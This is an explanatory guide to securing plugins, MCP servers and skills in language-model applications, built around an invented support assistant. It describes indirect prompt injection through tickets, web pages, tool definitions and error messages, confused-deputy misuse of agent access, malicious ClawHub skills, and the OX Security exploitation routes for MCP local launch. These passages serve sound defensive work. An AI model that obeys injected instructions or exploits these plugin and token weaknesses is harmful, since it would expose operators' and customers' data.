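# Third-party plugins and outside content in language-model applications: access control and incident records

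## How plugins and outside content enter a language-model application

A language-model application is a program that sends text to a large language model and acts on the text that comes back. The model alone cannot look up an order or send an email, so software companies write plugins, which are third-party extensions that give the application new data or actions. The host application is the program that runs the model, assembles its input and carries out the tool calls it requests. The operator is the organisation that runs the host application and decides which plugins it uses. Plugins bring in much outside content, meaning text or files that the operator does not control, such as customers' emails, support tickets, shared documents and web pages.

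Many host applications connect to their plugins through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. A plugin that offers tools or data over MCP is called an MCP server, and it may run on the user's machine or a remote one. In its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) calls MCP the de facto standard and warns that it has spread faster than its security model has developed. The agency describes weaknesses in real deployments, including missing access control and logs, and recommends controls that operators must add because the protocol does not enforce them.

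### A support assistant with five plugins

Take an invented company whose support staff work with an assistant of this kind. It has five plugins, all written by other firms:

- a ticket reader, which fetches customers' support tickets;
- a customer database, which looks up names, addresses and orders;
- an internal knowledge base, which searches the company's own procedures;
- a mail sender, which sends mail from the support address;
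- a web fetcher, which downloads public web pages.

The assistant makes 20,000 tool calls a day, 400 of which send mail. An employee who spent ten seconds checking each call would need about 56 hours to check one day's calls, but only a little over an hour to check the ones that send mail.

Each plugin is ordinary, but the combination deserves attention because one model handles all of their text, sometimes within a minute. Anybody can write a ticket or a web page, hardly any outsiders should see the customer records, and the mail sender sends text outside the company.

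In May 2026 six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on such systems, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. "Agentic" here means that a model takes actions through tools without continuous human intervention. The agencies advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant it broad or unrestricted access. The way the invented company handles its customer database appears to conflict with this advice.

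### One request, step by step

An employee asks the assistant to answer a ticket about a late parcel. The messages that follow come from the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), and the way the programs divide the work comes from its *Architecture* (2026). Both are parts of the specification dated 28 July 2026.

1. The host application asks each MCP server which tools it offers, with a message named `tools/list`. The server returns a tool definition for each: a name, a description in ordinary language and the parameters the tool accepts. The mail sender's definition might consist of the name `send_mail`, a sentence about sending mail from the support address, and fields for recipient, subject and body. The list may change later.

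2. The host application assembles the model's input from the operator's standing instructions, the tool definitions, the conversation so far and the employee's request. It may add outside content at this point too, for instance a document that the employee has attached. MCP has no rules for this step. The Model Context Protocol project leaves it to each application how to use the model and manage the text it receives.

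3. The model produces a tool request, which is output in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Here it names the ticket reader and gives the ticket's number. The model runs nothing itself. The employee did not have to mention the ticket reader either, because MCP tools are "model-controlled": the model selects them from the context.

4. The host application runs the request, refuses it or asks a person. The protocol's maintainers write that a human should always be able to deny a call. In the language of technical standards "should" marks a recommendation, so a host application that runs every call unasked can still conform, and at 20,000 calls a day the temptation is obvious.

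5. If the call goes ahead, the host application sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments. The server does the work and returns text, an image, a sound recording, structured data or a link to a file. It can also ask for more information first, such as a user name.

6. The host application adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The model may now request a look-up in the customer database, then a search of the knowledge base, then a mail. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer in place of a request.

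By the time the model drafts the mail, its input contains the customer's ticket, the customer's record and an internal procedure, along with everything that was there at the start. A plugin can add text to this input even when a call to it fails, because the maintainers advise host applications to pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its arguments and retry.

MCP keeps plugins apart at their connections. The full conversation stays with the host application, each server receives only what the host sends it, and no server should be able to see into another. This separation doesn't extend to the model's input, which contains both the ticket and the customer record. The model can copy a line from either into the arguments of its next tool call.

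The July 2026 version of the protocol also removed sessions. According to the Model Context Protocol project (2026), each request is now sent independently, with its protocol version and the name of the calling application attached. A server can no longer use the connection to link two look-ups to the same conversation. Linking them afterwards requires a trace identifier, a unique number that the host application passes through all the steps of one request.

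### Why instructions and data arrive in one stream

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Software joins the operator's instructions, the tool definitions, the employee's question and the ticket into that sequence, with markers showing where each part begins. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over text in a tool result, and the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, from six agencies, recommends arranging the input in a clear hierarchy of instructions. These measures help, but the markers are tokens too, and the priority is a learned tendency that can fail.

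Databases have a better solution to a similar problem. A programmer can send a query separately from its values, so the database engine never interprets a customer's surname as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to receive data separately from instructions.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in outside content or tool definitions, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, classify attackers by what they can influence. One type needs only to control a web page, PDF, email, ticket or code repository that the application will later retrieve. Another can tamper with the plugins or their tool definitions. Against a support assistant that reads tickets from the public, the first type needs no password or technical access, because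 anyone can submit a ticket. Natanzi and Tang add that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous where the model has permission to write to a database, so an operator cannot fully judge what a message could do from its wording alone.

Support tickets also show why a simple rule will not fix the problem. "Please send my invoice to my new address" is data, but it is also the kind of request the assistant exists to handle, so a model that ignored every request in a ticket would be useless. The operator needs a way to distinguish the requests a customer may make from those the customer may not. A filter that looks only at phrasing cannot make that distinction, because it depends on who the customer is and what the plugins permit.

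Plugin companies write the tool definitions, which enter the same stream. The six agencies warn that models more often select tools with persuasive descriptions, and that tools can send almost any instructions back to the model. The Model Context Protocol maintainers require host applications to treat the optional notes on a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Plugin authors can make it somewhat harder to hide instructions in a tool's results. MCP lets them declare the structure of those results, and the host application can check each result against that declaration. A field that must contain a delivery date leaves little room for a hidden instruction, but a field that holds a customer's message can still contain instructions of any length.

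### Three plugin designs

How much a plugin adds to this exposure depends on its design. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs: the ChatGPT plugins that OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, MCP servers, and skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with code, that a model loads to perform a particular kind of task.

| | ChatGPT plugins | MCP servers | Skills |
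|---|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | On the plugin author's servers | On the user's machine or a remote server | Wherever the host application runs it, in a sandbox or with the user's own rights |
| What bounds its powers | A published list of operations with typed parameters | Access tokens; for a local server, the rights of the account it runs under | Only the limits that the host application imposes |
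| Who reviews it | OpenAI, before publication | Nobody is obliged to | Nobody is obliged to |

An access token (middle column) is a credential that lets its holder act on an account without the password. Its scope lists the actions the holder may take and the data it may access. MCP's authorisation rules govern how the host application obtains a token and how the server checks it.

The developer of a ChatGPT plugin described its operations in OpenAPI, a standard format for web services, and the model composed requests to match. Users switched on plugins for each session, three at most according to a guide by MIT Sloan, and the model then chose whether to use them. Li and colleagues attribute the design's low uptake to the programming skill it required of developers and to its inability to express procedures with many steps. OpenAI stopped new installations on 19 March 2024 and let existing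 conversations run until 9 April, according to a notice on its community forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*.

Li and colleagues give this oldest design their best rating on every security dimension they assess, which seems generous. The published list limited what the model could ask for, but not what the plugin author's server did with a customer's data or what text it sent back. MIT Sloan's guide cautioned users at the time that OpenAI did not directly verify the third-party services behind the plugins.

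MCP removed much duplicated work. Linking ten applications to fifty tools could take up to 500 custom connections, but with a common protocol, each of the sixty programs implements it once. Central review was lost, however, because users typically install MCP servers straight from code repositories, and a server on the user's own machine may have that user's access to files. Li and colleagues say MCP partly separates data from instructions because the model calls typed operations. This separation applies to the arguments the model sends, but much less to the descriptions and results it receives.

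Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. The core of a skill is a file that consists entirely of instructions to the model, written in ordinary prose, so it contains no data for the model to keep apart from the instructions. Users typically approve a skill once, and the approval persists. The instructions can direct the model to run a script from the same folder, and the script can download more code.

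Such a script's access depends on the host application. Li and colleagues found that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's full local permissions in its coding tool Claude Code, although Claude Code has since added optional isolation. They see the lack of a binding statement of what a skill needs as the deeper fault, because without one neither users nor auditors can judge whether a sandbox is tight enough. This concern also applies to the support assistant once somebody adds a skill for writing refund letters.

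The designs have begun to merge. OpenAI's *Plugins* documentation reuses the word "plugin" for bundles of skills, MCP servers and optional screen elements, and OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* set requirements for everything in the ChatGPT Directory, including review and approval before publication. Prior review has therefore returned in one large directory, but it does not cover servers that an operator installs from elsewhere, and a remote server's developer can change its code after the review.

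### Distributed parts and a distributed record

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identified this difficulty in July 2024, before MCP existed, in a volume on generative AI usually called the Generative AI Profile. The volume is part of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). In an appendix, NIST warns that model inputs and the content that third-party plugins deliver are "often distributed, with inconsistent or insufficient access control". Its advice on disclosing incidents cites this as the reason to document and review plugins with particular care.

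NIST does not explain what it means by "distributed". The word has two senses here, and both fit.

Outsiders supply parts of the application and can change them. Five firms supply the support assistant's plugins, another may supply the model, customers write the tickets and strangers write the web pages. The NSA notes that an MCP server a user has already approved can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without new approval, and that users often do not learn of the change. An operator can guard against some of this by pinning each plugin, which fixes it to one exact version, usually by a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file). Pinning works well for code the operator holds, but it does not prevent changes to code on someone else's server.

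No single party holds the whole record of an incident. Suppose an assistant emails a customer's address to a stranger. The host application may have kept the conversation and the plugin call. The company that runs the email plugin has the delivery log, the model provider knows which version of the model ran, and the web page the assistant read has since changed. NIST observes that with so many third-party components and data sources, it may be hard to attribute a fault to any one of them, and that version histories and change management records can help incident responders. A version history is a dated list of the versions of a plugin, tool definition, prompt or model that were in use. A change record shows what changed, when and why, who approved it, and how to undo it.

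| Party | Controls | Can see |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin author | The plugin's code and tool definitions; for a remote plugin, the moment they change | Calls that reach its servers, with their arguments |
| Registry | Who may publish under a name; what it lists or removes | Descriptions of plugins, but no calls |
| Operator | Which plugins to connect, with what access; what enters the model's input; which calls run | Everything that passes through the host application, but not the inside of a remote plugin |
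| Model provider | The model and its versions | Input and output of the model when it runs on the provider's service |
| User | Their own requests, and approvals where the host application asks for them | Whatever the host application displays |

The table does not list the customer who writes a ticket, although that person controls part of the model's input. The customer sees only the reply.

Some checks are missed because each party can reasonably suppose that another is doing them. This can happen with the official list of public MCP servers. According to the Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the list's maintainers verify that a publisher owns the account or web domain in a server's name, but leave security scanning to the sites that host the code and the marketplaces that reuse the list. For one package format, the registry stores a hash of the file but leaves the installing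 program to validate it. The Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells readers to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, but they do not remove servers for having security vulnerabilities. These limits are openly stated and defensible for a volunteer-supported list, but an operator who mistakes a listing for a safety check may not find out until something goes wrong.

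The NSA cites MCP's own documentation, which says that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level, so whoever builds and runs the software must handle access control and logging. The user may see a box asking whether to send an email, with no indication that a sentence in a ticket prompted the request.

Of the five parties, the operator is best placed to own the risk. Only the operator can restrict the plugins, control the model's input and keep a record that links the steps, although it cannot look inside a remote plugin. The six agencies recommend that organisations define legal accountability and risk ownership for agentic systems in their policies. Without written terms, the plugin firm can blame the operator for granting too much access while the operator blames the plugin's behaviour, and the evidence either of them holds may support both claims.

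The agencies' guidance describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, mail and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The agencies call this a confused deputy, a trusted component that is tricked into using its access for someone who lacks it. The usual protection is least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the access its task needs.

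An audit log is a protected, time-ordered record of who or what took each action. Because a trusted agent carried out every step, the log looks legitimate, which delays detection. If a ticket led the support assistant to look up another customer's address, the database log would likewise show the assistant using its usual access token to run a query it had permission to run.

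## Listing and vetting plugins and content sources

An operator cannot limit plugins it does not know about. The support assistant officially has five, but employees may have added others or may run separate assistants on their own laptops. The NSA recommends an inventory of every deployed MCP component with its version, patch history and known security concerns, so that staff can respond quickly when someone discloses a vulnerability. For example, a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, let attackers run commands on the tester's machine until version 0.14.1 fixed it. An operator that had recorded only the program's name would still have to check every machine to find out which version it had.

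### Finding what is already connected

Plugins leave traces in several places, so the operator needs several searches. Configuration files are a good place to start, because host applications that launch MCP servers on the user's own machine usually read the launch command from one. PolicyLayer's *MCP STDIO Command Injection* prints a typical entry, with a server name, the program `npx` (which downloads and runs JavaScript packages), a package name and the folder `/data`. The entry shows which package runs and which folder it is meant to use. But it has no version number, so two laptops with identical entries may run different code, and the investigator has to look up the installed version separately. Skills need a separate search for folders that contain a file named `SKILL.md`.

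An administrator can check account authorisations to find plugins that have left nothing on a laptop. When an employee connects a plugin to a mailbox or code repository, the account provider normally records the grant, and an administrator can list the grants in the provider's settings. Some will belong to plugins that everyone has forgotten. This search misses plugins that use a password or key entered by hand.

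For MCP servers on the company's network, the NSA recommends regular scans and names several scanning tools, among them MCP Scanner and Ramparts. These can find servers that require no login, run outdated versions, lack approval or have open traffic to the internet. Servers may change ports, so the agency advises repeating the scans and comparing the reports. Network scans miss locally launched servers that exchange messages with a host application through the machine's standard input and output ("stdio"), which needs no network port. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, a summary for managers by a software-security company, recommends also searching for running processes that communicate over stdio.

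These searches will find employees' unapproved installations on company machines and accounts, but those on personal laptops are harder to find. Asking employees helps if an honest answer won't get them into trouble. Otherwise, someone who has connected the support mailbox to a private assistant to save an hour a day has good reason to keep quiet. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends comparing the register of approved agents with the agents actually running, and denying access to any that aren't on the register. The same routine works for plugins, with any that are missing from the inventory either added to it or disconnected.

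### An inventory entry for the mail sender

The invented company's mail sender runs on its publisher's servers. Its entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The support operations manager, by name |
| Publisher | The firm's registered name, web domain and security contact |
| Exact version | 3.2.0, according to the publisher; hash of the `send_mail` tool definition |
| Where it runs | The publisher's servers in Ireland |
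| Data reached | Recipient, subject and body of each mail, which can include customers' names, addresses and orders |
| Credentials held | An access token for the support address |
| Content brought in | Tool definition, delivery confirmations, error messages |
| Approval date | 12 October 2026 |

The owner should be a person, not a department such as IT, who can answer for the plugin and disconnect it, even outside office hours. The credentials field identifies the token and its storage location but never contains the token itself.

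The operator cannot check the version field and must rely on the publisher to report it accurately. The hash covers only the tool definition, which is the one part of the plugin the operator can see.

A plugin that only sends can still bring in outside content, so its "content brought in" entry should not be left blank. When a mail server rejects a message, it returns a line of free text, which the recipient's side writes. If the mail plugin passes that line on as an error message, a stranger who runs a mail server can put words into the model's input.

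### Content sources

The Australian Signals Directorate guidance advises that agents consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions. Somebody must assign those levels beforehand. A workable rule is to give each source the trust level of the least trusted person who can write to it.

| Source | Who can write to it | Trust level |
|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | Anyone | Low |
| Public web pages | Anyone | Low |
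| Customer database, order status | The company's order system | High |
| Customer database, delivery notes | Customers | Low |
| Internal knowledge base | Support staff | Medium |

The customer database needs two rows, even though one plugin fetches both kinds of text with the same query. A delivery note such as "leave with neighbour" comes from the customer, and storing it in the company's database does not make it more trustworthy. The knowledge base gets only a medium trust level because employees paste text from other sources into it. For example, a procedure that quotes a customer's email contains low-trust text, regardless of who saved the page.

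Each source also needs an owner and a record of which plugin fetches it. The trust level depends on who could have planted an instruction in the source, not on its accuracy. An employee's outdated article can therefore have a higher trust level than a stranger's correct web page.

### What a software bill of materials adds and misses

A plugin often contains dozens of software libraries by other authors. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of these components, with their suppliers, versions and dependencies. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance refers buyers of agentic systems to two documents about these lists from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. One of them sets out the minimum elements of a list.

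Suppose the knowledge-base plugin runs on the company's own server and someone discloses a flaw in a library for reading PDF files. The inventory lists the plugin's version, but only the bill of materials shows whether that version contains the library. The operator can check the bill of materials in minutes instead of writing to the publisher and waiting for a reply.

A bill of materials helps much less with the mail sender. The publisher can supply one for its service, but the operator cannot compare it with the software currently running on the publisher's servers.

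A bill of materials also doesn't show what a skill's ordinary-language instructions say. It can list a skill's `SKILL.md` file and its hash without showing that the file contains an instruction to copy every invoice to an outside address. It omits anything that arrives later as well, and the six agencies warn that tools may load new packages while they run. In the largest known group of malicious skills on the marketplace ClawHub, the documentation contained instructions for users to download the malware from elsewhere, so a complete and accurate bill of materials for such a skill could show nothing wrong.

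### What registries let through

ClawHub distributes skills for OpenClaw, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as a self-hosted AI assistant. In early February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace. An OpenClaw bot did part of the work, and the researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. They identified 341 malicious skills (12%), 335 of which appeared to belong to one campaign.

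The campaign's skills had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that listed another program to install first. Windows users received a password-protected archive, which antivirus software could not scan. Mac users pasted in a script that downloaded Atomic Stealer, commercial malware that copies passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Most of the skills were aimed at cryptocurrency traders and YouTube users, but 17 posed as connections to Gmail, Google Calendar and similar office services, which a support team might search for.

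By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills in a marketplace that had grown to more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen to about 8%. Li and colleagues cite at least 1,184 skills for a campaign that month in a major community marketplace, probably the same one.

These are all counts of published skills, not of the people who installed them. Li and colleagues report that a later campaign, which stole login keys and cloud credentials, ran throughout July 2026 and reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it. Its targets included automated build servers, which may install the same package many times a day, so the number of affected organisations could be far smaller.

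Some attackers rely on users mistyping a name. Koi counted 29 skills whose names resemble that of ClawHub's command-line program, such as `clawhubb` and `cllawhub`. MCP servers have the same problem. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) attributes it to the lack of vetting on MCP registries, which lets attackers hijack harmless servers or trick users into downloading malicious ones. The NSA describes a variant that doesn't depend on typing errors, in which some host applications look up tool names automatically in public registries or local files, and attackers have used matching names to get their own code loaded. An inventory should therefore record the exact address a plugin came from as well as its name.

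OX Security submitted a malicious server to eleven MCP marketplaces as a test. Nine accepted it without review. The GitHub-managed registry blocked it, and OX Security's summary does not account for the eleventh. With one submission to each marketplace, the test measured whether the server would be listed, not how soon a moderator would have removed it or how many people would have installed it. The result is still good evidence that a listing is a very weak sign of safety.

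In *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, OX Security advises companies to use only "official" directories, such as GitHub's, and block the rest. The word "official" is misleading, because the MCP project's own official registry leaves security scanning to others. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance has a stricter rule, an allow list of particular tools and versions that somebody regularly verifies. This rule is better because even a careful registry can still admit a bad plugin.

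An allow list works only if the host application refuses everything else. The NSA suggests running MCP's registry software internally so that employees can find the approved servers in one place. This should also reduce unapproved installations, because people mostly bypass a process when it is slower than the alternative.

### The dispute over MCP's local launch

A local server often runs with all of the user's rights, so the way it starts matters a great deal. OX Security and Anthropic disagree about who should make startup safe.

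To start a local server, the host application takes a command and its arguments, usually from the configuration file. Anthropic's software development kits, which are libraries for building on MCP, pass both to the operating system, which runs the command. Nothing checks that the command starts an MCP server. According to the security company ARMO, if it does something else, the caller gets an error, but the command has already run.

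OX Security calls this a flaw in the architecture, which every developer who uses the kits inherits. Its researchers describe four ways to exploit it:

- typing a launch command into a web form that an application leaves open to visitors;
- getting past the filters of applications that try to restrict such commands;
- hiding instructions in a web page so that a coding assistant edits its own configuration file;
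- publishing a malicious server on a marketplace.

Researchers ran commands on six production platforms, and their reports led to at least ten entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In the coding tool Windsurf, hidden instructions worked without any click from the user.

OX Security cites more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total. The download count includes repeat and automated downloads. The 200,000 figure is an upper estimate, but PolicyLayer gives it as the number of publicly accessible servers.

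OX Security contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of Anthropic. Anthropic replied that launching a process is an explicit part of how such servers work, and that the design "does represent a secure default". It declined to change the protocol, and OX Security published its findings on 15 April.

Other developers took a similar view. LangChain, which makes a popular framework for language-model applications, said application authors must check input from untrusted sources, and the coding tool Cursor pointed out that users must accept any edit to the configuration file. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* also lists Amazon and NVIDIA projects among those that rejected its report. Some developers argued that their products exist to let users run code, and others that the code runs in a sandbox. OX Security concedes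 that a sandbox protects other users' data, but adds that an attacker could still use the machine for cryptocurrency mining or as a relay.

In the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the maintainers write that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and warn that the stdio connection is not a sandbox. According to the security company Cantina, the project's security guidance requires explicit consent, transparency and sandboxing when setting up local servers.

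The risk depends on who can write the command. If a laptop's owner types it, the launcher gives them no new power. If it comes from a public web form, or from a model that has just processed a hostile page, the launcher lets a stranger decide what program runs. Anthropic's argument is sound when the owner types the command, but OX Security's catalogue entries show how often developers have built systems that accept commands from strangers.

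OX Security proposes that the kits run only commands declared in a manifest, or only those on an allow list. A stricter default would have made the most common mistake harder to make, but OX Security overstates the effect when it says this single change would instantly protect every project downstream. Its own table of vulnerabilities includes the framework Upsonic, which already had an allow list that attackers could bypass through the arguments of permitted programs. Neither change would stop a malicious server from a marketplace if it is a genuine MCP server and starts as intended.

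Without waiting for the two sides to agree, an operator can treat configuration files as programs and restrict who may edit them, refuse launch commands that come from users or models, and run local servers in a sandbox with access to only the files they need.

### Vetting a plugin

The reviewer should start at the publisher's own website and follow its link to the plugin, because searching a marketplace by name can turn up lookalikes. The reviewer should then confirm that the publisher controls the code repository or, for a remote plugin, the server's address, and that somebody answers messages sent to the security contact.

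A plugin can pass identity checks even if an intruder published it through the publisher's own systems. VentureBeat reports that in a 2026 attack on software packages, 84 malicious packages carried valid provenance, a signed record of the repository and build process that produced them. The attackers had published from the correct repository and through the correct process, using a legitimately issued token.

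The reviewer next checks whether the plugin is still maintained. The NSA warns that many popular MCP servers, including some that handle files, web browsers and office software, no longer have active maintainers. The reviewer can look at the date of the last release and how long earlier security reports stayed open. OX Security suggests treating an open-source project as high-risk if it takes more than 30 days to respond to a critical issue. This cut-off is arbitrary, but a small team can apply it in five minutes.

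#### Reading the code and the text

The NSA advises organisations that audit code to apply their strictest review to MCP servers. A quick look would miss the backdoors in two of the skills that Koi found. Both skills contained hundreds of lines of working code for searching a prediction market, with a backdoor at around line 180 that gave the attacker control of the machine when the user ran an ordinary search. According to Koi, reviewers often concentrate on the installation steps. A reviewer therefore has to check every place where the code runs a command, opens a connection or reads a credential. A third skill, a supposed weather tool, read the assistant's settings file and posted its contents to an outside address, and this check would have been enough to find the lines that did so.

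Tool definitions, `SKILL.md` files and documentation, including the prerequisites, need the same attention as the code. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* distinguishes two effects of a malicious tool description. The description can directly prompt the model to take extra actions, such as extracting private data, or it can change how the model uses a harmless tool from another publisher.

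A plugin's definition can affect how the model uses other plugins, so a reviewer should read the definitions of all connected plugins together. If the web fetcher's definition contains a sentence about whom to copy into emails, the mail sender will do the damage, but a review of the mail sender alone would find nothing. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance also recommends a standard format for tool descriptions, without persuasive language. For example, a reviewer should remove the phrase "the most reliable source for all customer questions" from a tool's description before the model reads it.

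For a remote plugin such as the mail sender, the reviewer can read the text but usually not the code. The publisher may provide an outside audit, which is useful but covers only the software as it was on the day of the audit.

#### How far to trust a scanner

Operators use automated scanners because nobody can read thousands of skills by hand, but the results depend heavily on what a scanner counts. Li and colleagues cite a January 2026 study that scanned 42,447 skills and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, across 14 patterns that included prompt injection and data theft. Koi's figure of 12% a few weeks later is consistent with this, because Koi counted skills built to do harm, whereas a vulnerability can be an honest mistake. This difference alone can make two scanners classify the same skill differently, and an operator who refuses every skill with a warning may refuse a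 quarter of those available.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common malicious plugins are. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On ClawHub in early February, if Koi's count of 341 malicious skills is correct, it would flag 307 malicious skills and 126 harmless ones, and miss 34. About three alarms in ten would be false. In a marketplace of the same size where 1% of skills were malicious, the same scanner would flag 26 malicious skills and 141 harmless ones, so more than eight alarms in ten would be false. A seller's accuracy figure therefore means little unless the buyer knows what share of the test set was malicious.

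Malicious skills that a scan misses matter more to an operator than false alarms, and they are harder to count. Koi validated the skills it flagged but does not estimate how many malicious ones it missed. Its free checking tool, Clawdex, compares a skill with a database of skills Koi has already flagged, so a clean result means only that the skill is not in the database. Scanners also need vetting, because by mid-February the malicious skills on ClawHub included fake security scanners.

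#### A trial in a sandbox

Running a plugin in a test environment can reveal problems that were missed when reading its code. The tester sets up a separate machine that cannot connect to the company's systems, fills it with invented customer records and supplies credentials that open only a test mailbox. The tester then has the plugin do its ordinary work, because a backdoor may run only during a particular task, as the one at line 180 did when somebody searched. During the test, the tester records which files the plugin opens and which addresses it contacts, and compares them with the publisher's description.

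A simple test for leaks also works on remote plugins. The tester gives an invented customer an email address that exists nowhere else. If a stranger writes to it, the data has leaked. Receiving no mail is weaker evidence that the data is safe, because a publisher could copy the address and never use it. A trial also cannot catch a plugin that becomes malicious after approval.

### Admit, restrict or refuse

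The reviewer makes one of three decisions and records it in the inventory with the reasons. Admitting a plugin makes sense when it has passed the checks and the company could tolerate the harm if one of the checks was wrong. The reviewer should automatically refuse a plugin when they cannot confirm its publisher, when its documentation directs users to download a program from an unrelated site, or when a tool definition contains instructions meant to direct other plugins. Most remote plugins leave some question unresolved, so the sensible decision is to admit them with restrictions.

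Minor plugins need the same review as major ones. In another hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an organisation adds a scheduling component to its support agent without a thorough review, and an attacker uses the component to reach customer accounts, billing and refunds.

The invented company refuses a free skill for writing refund letters because its prerequisites include a download from a file-sharing site. An employee writes a replacement in an afternoon, which is quicker than vetting a stranger's skill when all that's needed is a page of prose instructions. The mail sender passes the identity and maintenance checks, its tool definition is plain, and the trial produces no surprises. But its code is on the publisher's servers, where the reviewer can't see it, and it can send customers' data to anyone with an email address. The reviewer therefore approves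 it with restrictions, which the company still has to decide.

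## Deciding what each plugin may access

The company restricts the mail sender mainly through access tokens. If the token permits only sending, the plugin cannot read or delete the support mailbox, even if the model requests it. Remote plugins usually get their tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program limited access to an account on another service.

### The consent flow

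When an employee first connects the assistant to the mail sender, an authorisation server logs the employee in and issues the token. The plugin's publisher or another company may run this server. These steps follow the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July specification.

1. The host application sends the mail sender a request without a token. The mail sender refuses it with the web's standard "401 Unauthorized" response, which links to the details of its authorisation server and may list the scopes it needs.

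2. The host application fetches the authorisation server's description and records the server's exact name.

3. The host application presents a client ID, which identifies it to the authorisation server.

4. The host application makes up a random secret and opens the employee's browser at the authorisation server. The link contains a hash of the secret, the scopes, the mail sender's address and a return address for the browser.

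5. The employee logs in, reads a consent page describing the access and approves it.

6. The authorisation server sends the browser to the return address with a short-lived code. It should include its own name, which the host application compares with the one it recorded.

7. The host application sends the code and the original secret straight to the authorisation server, which checks the secret against the hash and returns an access token. It may add a refresh token, which the host application can exchange for new access tokens without asking the employee again.

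8. The host application attaches the access token to every request it sends to the mail sender.

Using an intermediate code protects against interception. Links end up in browser histories and logs, so the code may leak, but a thief cannot exchange it for an access token without the secret, which never passed through the browser. This safeguard is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), and a host application must refuse to continue if the authorisation server doesn't support it.

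At this point the assistant can call the mail sender, but the mail sender cannot send anything yet, because the company's mail provider has its own login. Someone at the company must complete a similar flow there, which gives the mail sender's publisher a token for the support address. The host application never receives that token.

### What a token contains

Some tokens are random strings that a server has to look up. Others contain readable fields and a digital signature, so a server can check them by itself. A signed token for the mail sender might contain these fields:

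| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The mail sender's authorisation server | Shows whose signature to check |
| Subject | Employee 217 | Identifies the person who consented |
| Client | The support assistant | Identifies the program that received the token |
| Audience | The mail sender | Limits where the token is valid |
| Scope | `mail.send` | Limits what the holder may do |
| Expiry | 14:15, fifteen minutes after issue | Limits how long the token is valid |

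Anyone who has such a token can normally use it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that attackers can copy tokens from storage or logs and make requests that look legitimate. Expiry limits the damage to fifteen minutes in this example, unless the thief also has the refresh token. For applications that cannot keep a secret, such as those on laptops, the authorisation server must replace the refresh token each time the application uses it. If the thief and the host application both try to use the same refresh token, the later attempt fails, and the server can detect the theft.

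To revoke access, the employee or an administrator withdraws the grant at the authorisation server. The server then stops issuing tokens, but a plugin that checks only signatures will accept an existing token until it expires. The company has to revoke the mail sender's token for the support address in the mail provider's settings, because removing the mail sender from the assistant does not revoke it.

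In May 2026 the NSA criticised MCP for having no protocol-level rules on refreshing, revoking and reusing tokens. The criticism still largely holds, because the July specification only recommends short-lived tokens and gives no procedure for revoking them. An operator should ask each publisher how long its tokens last and how soon a revocation takes effect.

The audience field stops one plugin from using its token at another. Suppose all five of the support assistant's plugins accepted any token from the company's login service. The web fetcher's publisher could take the token that arrives with a request, present it to the customer database and read records as the employee. With an audience check, the database plugin rejects the token because its audience field lists the web fetcher. MCP requires the host application to name the intended plugin when it asks for a token, and requires the plugin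 to reject tokens meant for others. The authorisation server must also use that name to bind the token to the plugin.

### Why a plugin must not pass a token on

MCP forbids the mail sender from forwarding the employee's token to the mail provider, a practice known as token passthrough, even though this could save the plugin's publisher some work. A plugin that calls another service must use a separate token issued by that service's authorisation server.

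The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes several risks of sending requests with somebody else's token. The mail provider may limit how much the mail sender can send, but that limit won't work if the requests arrive with another party's token. The provider's logs may also attribute the requests to the wrong party, which would mislead an investigator from the start. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use the token at the others.

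A reviewer can test part of this during the sandbox trial by sending the plugin a valid token that another service issued for a throwaway account. The plugin should return "401 Unauthorized". If it carries out the request instead, it is not checking the token's audience, and the company should reject the plugin or insist on a fix.

### One shared account or one per employee

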